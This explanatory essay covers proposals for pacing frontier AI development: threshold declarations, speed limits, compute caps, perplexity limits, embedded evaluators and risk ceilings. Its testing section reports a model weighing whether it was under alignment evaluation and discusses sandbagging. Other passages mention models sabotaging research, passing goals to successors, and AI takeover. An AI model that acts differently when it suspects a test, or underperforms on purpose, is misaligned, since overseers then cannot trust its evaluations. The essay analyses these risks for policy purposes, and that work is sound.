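Zinner compared three versions of the filing for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had seen in current models. The day before, it had said that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

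Developers have good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done, so a threshold that required proof would have the same fault as Yudkowsky's late alarms. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and in this case they could check very little. Anthropic kept METR from publishing most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying the information could "accelerate other AI developers".

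Competition therefore makes it harder to raise a convincing alarm, because the evidence that would persuade a rival that AI is dangerously close to improving itself may also show the rival how to get there. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who as Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide when the company has crossed a threshold, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then see the evidence, though rivals and the public still might not.

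METR's finding reached a wide audience. AP (2026) reported it the same day, and Mowshowitz writes that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Anthropic's own declaration got much less publicity. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

It also did not require anyone to slow down. At the threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for better security and closer monitoring, which includes logging all critical development work and using AI systems to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. These precautions are useful, but the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was voluntary. A rival who read the filing would have learned that Anthropic expected to go faster, which in an assurance game is a reason to race.

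### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Any threshold needs a test, but a test can't measure further progress once models can do everything in it, and AI models reach that point quickly. The critics' two-month limit would face this problem. In November, METR estimated that the best public models could do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so if the length of the tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach the limit in about 13 months. Before then, somebody would have to design tasks of that length and pay skilled people to spend two months on each for comparison.

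Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests in 2024, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This lets them use the latest evidence, but two honest companies can judge the same model differently. Outsiders also find it harder to tell when a company has reinterpreted a threshold for convenience.

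Models may also notice when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's framework addresses the related problem of "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Testers who can't prevent this are supposed to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. That is sensible, but a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to keep that estimate low.

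### Speed limits

At the end of 2026, several people proposed rules that would do more than announce a threshold. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts such rules by what they restrict. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI research, safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard, and speed limits cap the rate of progress. He would combine all three in sequence, and he wants the details ready soon because he expects the pace of AI to frighten politicians. If they have no careful plan by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

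Amodei included a speed limit in the legislation he outlined in November. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

The faster research gets, the more a fixed wait slows it. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models and can't start the next until the wait is over. A 60-day wait would reduce its output from three generations a year to two. If AI cut the work to 20 days, the company could build 18 generations a year without the wait but only four or five with it. The 14-day version would still allow almost 11, so it would do far less to restrain rapid self-improvement. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

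A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as "much stronger". A law requiring the wait would change incentives, because no American developer could gain by skipping it, while a voluntary rule at one company mostly shows good faith.

One option from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would make companies wait longer before using a model for AI research, perhaps until nine months after it finished training. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. Auditors would have to tell which uses count as AI research, which is difficult when the same model writes code for the whole company.

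### Limits on computing

Auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge research. Another option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety work, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent. A company that secretly used this share to make its models more capable would be giving that work to its rivals.

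*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) later developed this idea. Companies would regularly disclose how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place.

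Disclosures address trust and an enforced cap addresses incentives, but Leicht thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily. For instance, a company could collect training data from its customers' requests and count the computing as customer service. Researchers can also find ways to get better results from the same inputs, so regulators would probably have to lower the cap over time.

### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

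Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits in November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next word, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

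This has advantages as a shared measure because every company can test its models on the same passages, and models don't reach a perfect score as they do on exams. It would help mainly with beliefs, by giving rivals one number to discuss instead of dozens of disputed benchmarks.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company facing a limit would want a worse score, and it could presumably train a model to be slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less useful.

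Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving how well it predicts text. This objection is especially serious because a limit based on perplexity alone could move effort into the stage of training that worried OpenAI and Anthropic most. Both companies thought reinforcement learning had contributed to the summer's accidents.

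### Evaluators and risk ceilings

All these rules depend on someone who can see inside the companies. Embedded evaluators address trust directly, and METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of what they might achieve and where they might fail. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide which non-public facts METR published. METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself.

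Evaluators could give rivals useful information without revealing trade secrets. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment is the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access to a model. If evaluators at every company published that date promptly, rivals could detect a hidden lead much sooner while learning little about how the company built the model. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could keep up once AI systems were rapidly building their own successors, so evaluators probably need a speed limit to do their job.

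Lifland and colleagues would ideally have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a ceiling on it, for example less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward anything that makes AI safer, including slower methods. But a company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent. The estimates would also be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues worry about how an incompetent or malicious government might use them.

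| Proposal | Trigger | Required action | Verification | Main weakness | Obstacle addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | A much stronger model | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next | Outside auditors and evaluators | Many small steps may not count | Incentives |
| Nine-month rule | A model finishes training | Keep it out of AI research for nine months | Auditors inside companies | Hard to define AI research | Incentives |
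| Larsen and Dean's cap | A fixed starting date | Spend at most 15 percent of computing on capabilities | Audited disclosures | Companies can relabel work | Trust and incentives |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | An agreed level of ability | Show adequate safeguards | A shared perplexity test | Misses important skills | Belief |
| Embedded evaluators | None, since they watch continuously | Give outsiders the access of employees | Evaluators' reports | Redactions and dependence on the company | Trust |
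| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk above the ceiling | Make development safer or slower | Independent assessors | Subjective estimates | Belief and incentives |

### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to train fewer models could look like such an agreement. It might be illegal even if the companies meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. European Union law expressly covers agreements to limit technical development.

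This does the most harm when trust is the only obstacle, because companies that would keep a promise to one another may not be free to make it. They can still slow down separately, let in evaluators and publish conditional promises, as Anthropic has done. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed.

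But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.
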